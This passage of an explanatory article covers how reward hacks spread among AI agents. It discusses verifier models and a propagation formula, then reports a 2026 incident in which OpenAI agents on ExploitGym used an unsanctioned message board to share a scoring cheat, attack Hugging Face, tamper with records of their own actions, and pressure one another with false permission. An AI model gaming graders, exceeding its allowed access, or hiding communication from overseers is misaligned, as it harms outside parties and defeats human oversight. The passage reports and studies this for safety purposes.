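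A separate verifier model, which accepts or rejects each program, blocked most hacks. Most of the verifiers tested accepted more hacks when told that the program had passed the automated tests, so the flaw in the tests also made the review less reliable. In another version, the planner and programmer could try again after a rejection. Every verifier then reduced the number of hacks delivered, and several reduced it to zero or nearly zero, but those verifiers also rejected some genuine solutions.

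Those wrong rejections do more than waste work. If a verifier accepts a share a of hacks and a share b of other passing programs, the propagation factor becomes

R × a/b.

With the estimate of 3.40, a rare hack stops spreading only if a/b is below about 0.29. Suppose a verifier accepts 10 per cent of hacks and 80 per cent of other programs. R then falls to 0.43. If it instead accepts 20 per cent of hacks and 50 per cent of other programs, R is 1.36, so hacks keep spreading even though the verifier rejects four out of five of them. The formula assumes that these rates don't depend on what the programmer has read.

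None of the programmers trained against these verifiers, and such training might have taught them to exploit the verifiers, as policies do with other AI judges. Hu and colleagues recommend checking final programs with a grader that does not share the first grader's flaws. Their tests covered only Python tasks and three known tricks, and they tested review only on hacks that spread through plans.

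### The Hugging Face incident

In those experiments, researchers decided what each agent would share. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI began sharing exploits through a channel nobody meant to give them. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of security tasks in which an agent must exploit a weakness in software and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. A large group then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

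OpenAI invited two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task and let them work out the flag without solving it. Some agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, but these agents posted their conclusion on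 the board, so the mistake spread along with the exploit. Agents then spent days looking for ways to make their answers appear legitimate.

METR concludes that the attack grew out of this work and that its main purpose was to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions. Both motives were probably present, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that many agents kept attacking days after they had found the correct flag, which supports METR's view. The attack did not improve the agents' scores.

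METR judges that the agents, by working together, reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, though it says it is hard to know how much the coordination helped without further experiments. Some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own task to give the others information. They may have had little score to lose, because recruiters on the board often approached agents with little of their budget left, and told some that their own task was already lost.

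More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One hesitated, then continued after another agent posted permission to proceed, which it had no authority to give, and set a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused to take part, and some argued against particular tactics.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions to fool the scorer. METR found successful alterations, all of them small, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. The two accounts give different impressions of how well the tampering worked, but they may refer to different records.

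The incident fits one part of the propagation model. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The honest success rate, u, is close to zero on such tasks, so even a slight willingness to copy makes R large. The formula can't give a value of R for the incident, though, because the agents chose what to read and could persuade one another directly.

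One case can't show how often agents will share exploits when they have the chance. OpenAI calls this case an outlier that combined impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. Its models were also running without the usual safeguards. In a later test, the software and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products could reduce attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. There is also no comparison with the same agents on the same tasks without a message board, so it is unclear how many would have attacked outside systems on their own.

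The outside evidence also has limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the investigators looked only at 7 to 13 July. METR worked at OpenAI for six days, relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and could not question the main model involved. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, but METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

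### Sharing that training rewarded

The agents had shared exploits before. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note in a shared system asking other agents for a file it needed. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and by 26 May some were using shared information to get around restrictions on internet access. OpenAI rebuilt the system in early July, which wiped the messages, but within days agents had found another way to communicate.

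OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication began with legitimate teamwork training, where agents benefit from working together through an official tool. In rare cases, agents then improvised other channels in tasks where that tool was switched off, and training reinforced this. During one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kinds, such as passing data to other agents, became much more common.

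Hacks can also spread through training, a route that Hu and colleagues did not test. Their targets copied hacks from what they had just read, and their weights did not change. If sharing an exploit earns reward during training, a model can also learn a general habit of looking for other agents and asking them for help. Clearing the message board would remove the stored exploits but not that habit. OpenAI is now building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, and has begun to reward models for stopping safely when a task is impossible.
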